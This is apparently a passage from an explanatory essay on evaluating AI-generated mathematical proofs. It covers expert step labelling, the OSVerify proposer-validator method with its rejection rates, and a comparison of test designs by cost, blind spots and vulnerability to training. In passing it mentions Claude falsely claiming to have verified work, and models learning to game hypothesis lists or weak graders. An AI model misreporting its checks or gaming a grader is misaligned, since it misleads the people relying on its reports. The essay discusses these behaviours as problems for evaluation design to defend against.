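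The experts gave no credit for "X follows from Y" if the solution didn't support Y or didn't use it properly. This rule catches many substitutions but marks them the same way as other errors. The experts labelled 780 steps incorrect, including every step that depended on an earlier mistake, so there must be fewer separate mistakes.

Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models as checkers. GPT-5 averaged 86.5% accuracy, with correct and incorrect steps weighted equally. Weak checkers approved nearly everything. Judging from its scores, Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 10% of the incorrect ones. Newer models do much better. When Barkallah and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini eight tries per solution, it found about 90% of the incorrect steps with or without their rewriting method, but the rewriting reduced false alarms.

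The experts would also have to label the type of each error to separate substitution from failed reasoning. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) comes close, with one category for unsupported premises and misapplied theorems and another for errors such as circular arguments and wrong calculations. But the second category also includes unjustified leaps, so a step justified only by the word "clearly" could end up there. The study also found that a model can avoid an error in its own proofs and still miss it in someone else's.

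OSVerify, described by Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, divides the checking between two agents. The idea is that confirming a suspected error is easier than finding one. It works as follows:

1. The proposer looks for errors in the whole solution, then splits it into halves and quarters and searches each part, with the full text still available.
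2. For each suspected error, the validator decides whether it is unreal, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It repeats this judgement 16 times.
3. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one suspected error received. OSVerify rejects the solution if this score reaches a chosen threshold.

Correct solutions to hard problems are rare, and a checker that rejects one could lose a discovery. Nie and colleagues therefore measured how many invalid solutions OSVerify could reject while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. They compared it with a vote among 16 separate judgements of the whole solution, using the fairly weak model gpt-oss-120b for both.

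| Invalid solutions rejected | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Suppose 1,000 candidate proofs, of which 100 are valid (an invented proportion), are filtered before experts read them. At the First Proof rates, experts would read about 577 invalid proofs after voting but only 378 after OSVerify, and either method would reject up to 5 valid ones. OSVerify would save a lot of work but still let through 42% of the invalid proofs.

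The real saving might be smaller, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used to measure the results. The First Proof set also has only 35 valid solutions, according to Liu, one of OSVerify's developers, so the 5% limit allows only one wrong rejection. A slightly different sample could change the threshold and the result. However, Nie and colleagues used weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability, so current models should do better on this set.

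They used stronger models to check research papers. Experts confirmed the mistakes that OSVerify found in the 11 OpenAI preprints, although the papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections. OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. Other AI systems, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had missed it in twelve rounds of checks. Liu estimates that checking a paper takes one to five hours.

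The OSVerify result is a big improvement on early attempts. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes a test on 83 published papers with 91 known errors. The best model, o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its reports matched a known error. These figures aren't directly comparable with the OSVerify result, because the OSVerify papers are selected cases and don't show how many errors the system missed.

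A paper that passes OSVerify can still be wrong. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a similar method for economic theory, warns that an error shared by the proposer and the checker would go undetected. If both agents wrongly treat the phi-four measure as equivalent to the free field measure in three dimensions, neither will flag a proof that relies on that equivalence. OSVerify also assesses how serious an error is but not what caused it, so diagnosing substitution would require auditing the steps it flags.

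### Cost, blind spots and training to the test

The designs have different weaknesses. The last column is a judgement, since the studies above didn't train models to defeat their tests.

| Design | Main cost | What it can miss | How easily training could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four versions of each problem | Writing hundreds of new problems | Substitution that the paraphrase also triggers | Easily for familiar conditions |
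| Hypothesis audit | Expert time, or a long model run, for each proof | Unnamed rules and unwritten conventions | Fairly easily, with plausible but false entries |
| Definition and use | A few short questions per theorem | Whether the model uses its knowledge in a long proof | Easily for a fixed list of theorems |
| Missing derivation | An extra answer and a grader for each step | Whether the model had the argument at first | With difficulty, if the grader is reliable |
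| Credit for marked gaps | An expert to judge what remains | Gaps that the model doesn't notice | Easily, if marking a gap costs nothing |
| Step checking | Hours for each solution or paper | The cause of an error | By exploiting the checker's blind spots |

The hypothesis audit is especially vulnerable to training effects if the model writes the list itself. A model rewarded for listing conditions could learn to write "the interval is closed" without checking the interval, which would move the substitution into the list. Claude's false claims of verification in Schwartz's project were a similar problem. A separate checker should therefore compare each entry with the proof.

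Tests that ask for derivations are harder to game because the best way to pass is to give a valid argument. But a model can still learn to write invalid arguments that a weak grader accepts, so developers should not use the final test's checker in training.

A practical evaluation could start with the four versions of each problem and the short questions about theorems. If a model often cites a theorem where it doesn't apply but can correctly state and sort the theorem's conditions, researchers could audit those proofs and ask the model for the missing arguments. Experts could then focus on cases where the model's reply looks convincing or the checkers disagree. They should also read a random sample of the proofs that passed, because they would otherwise never see a substitution that every checker missed.
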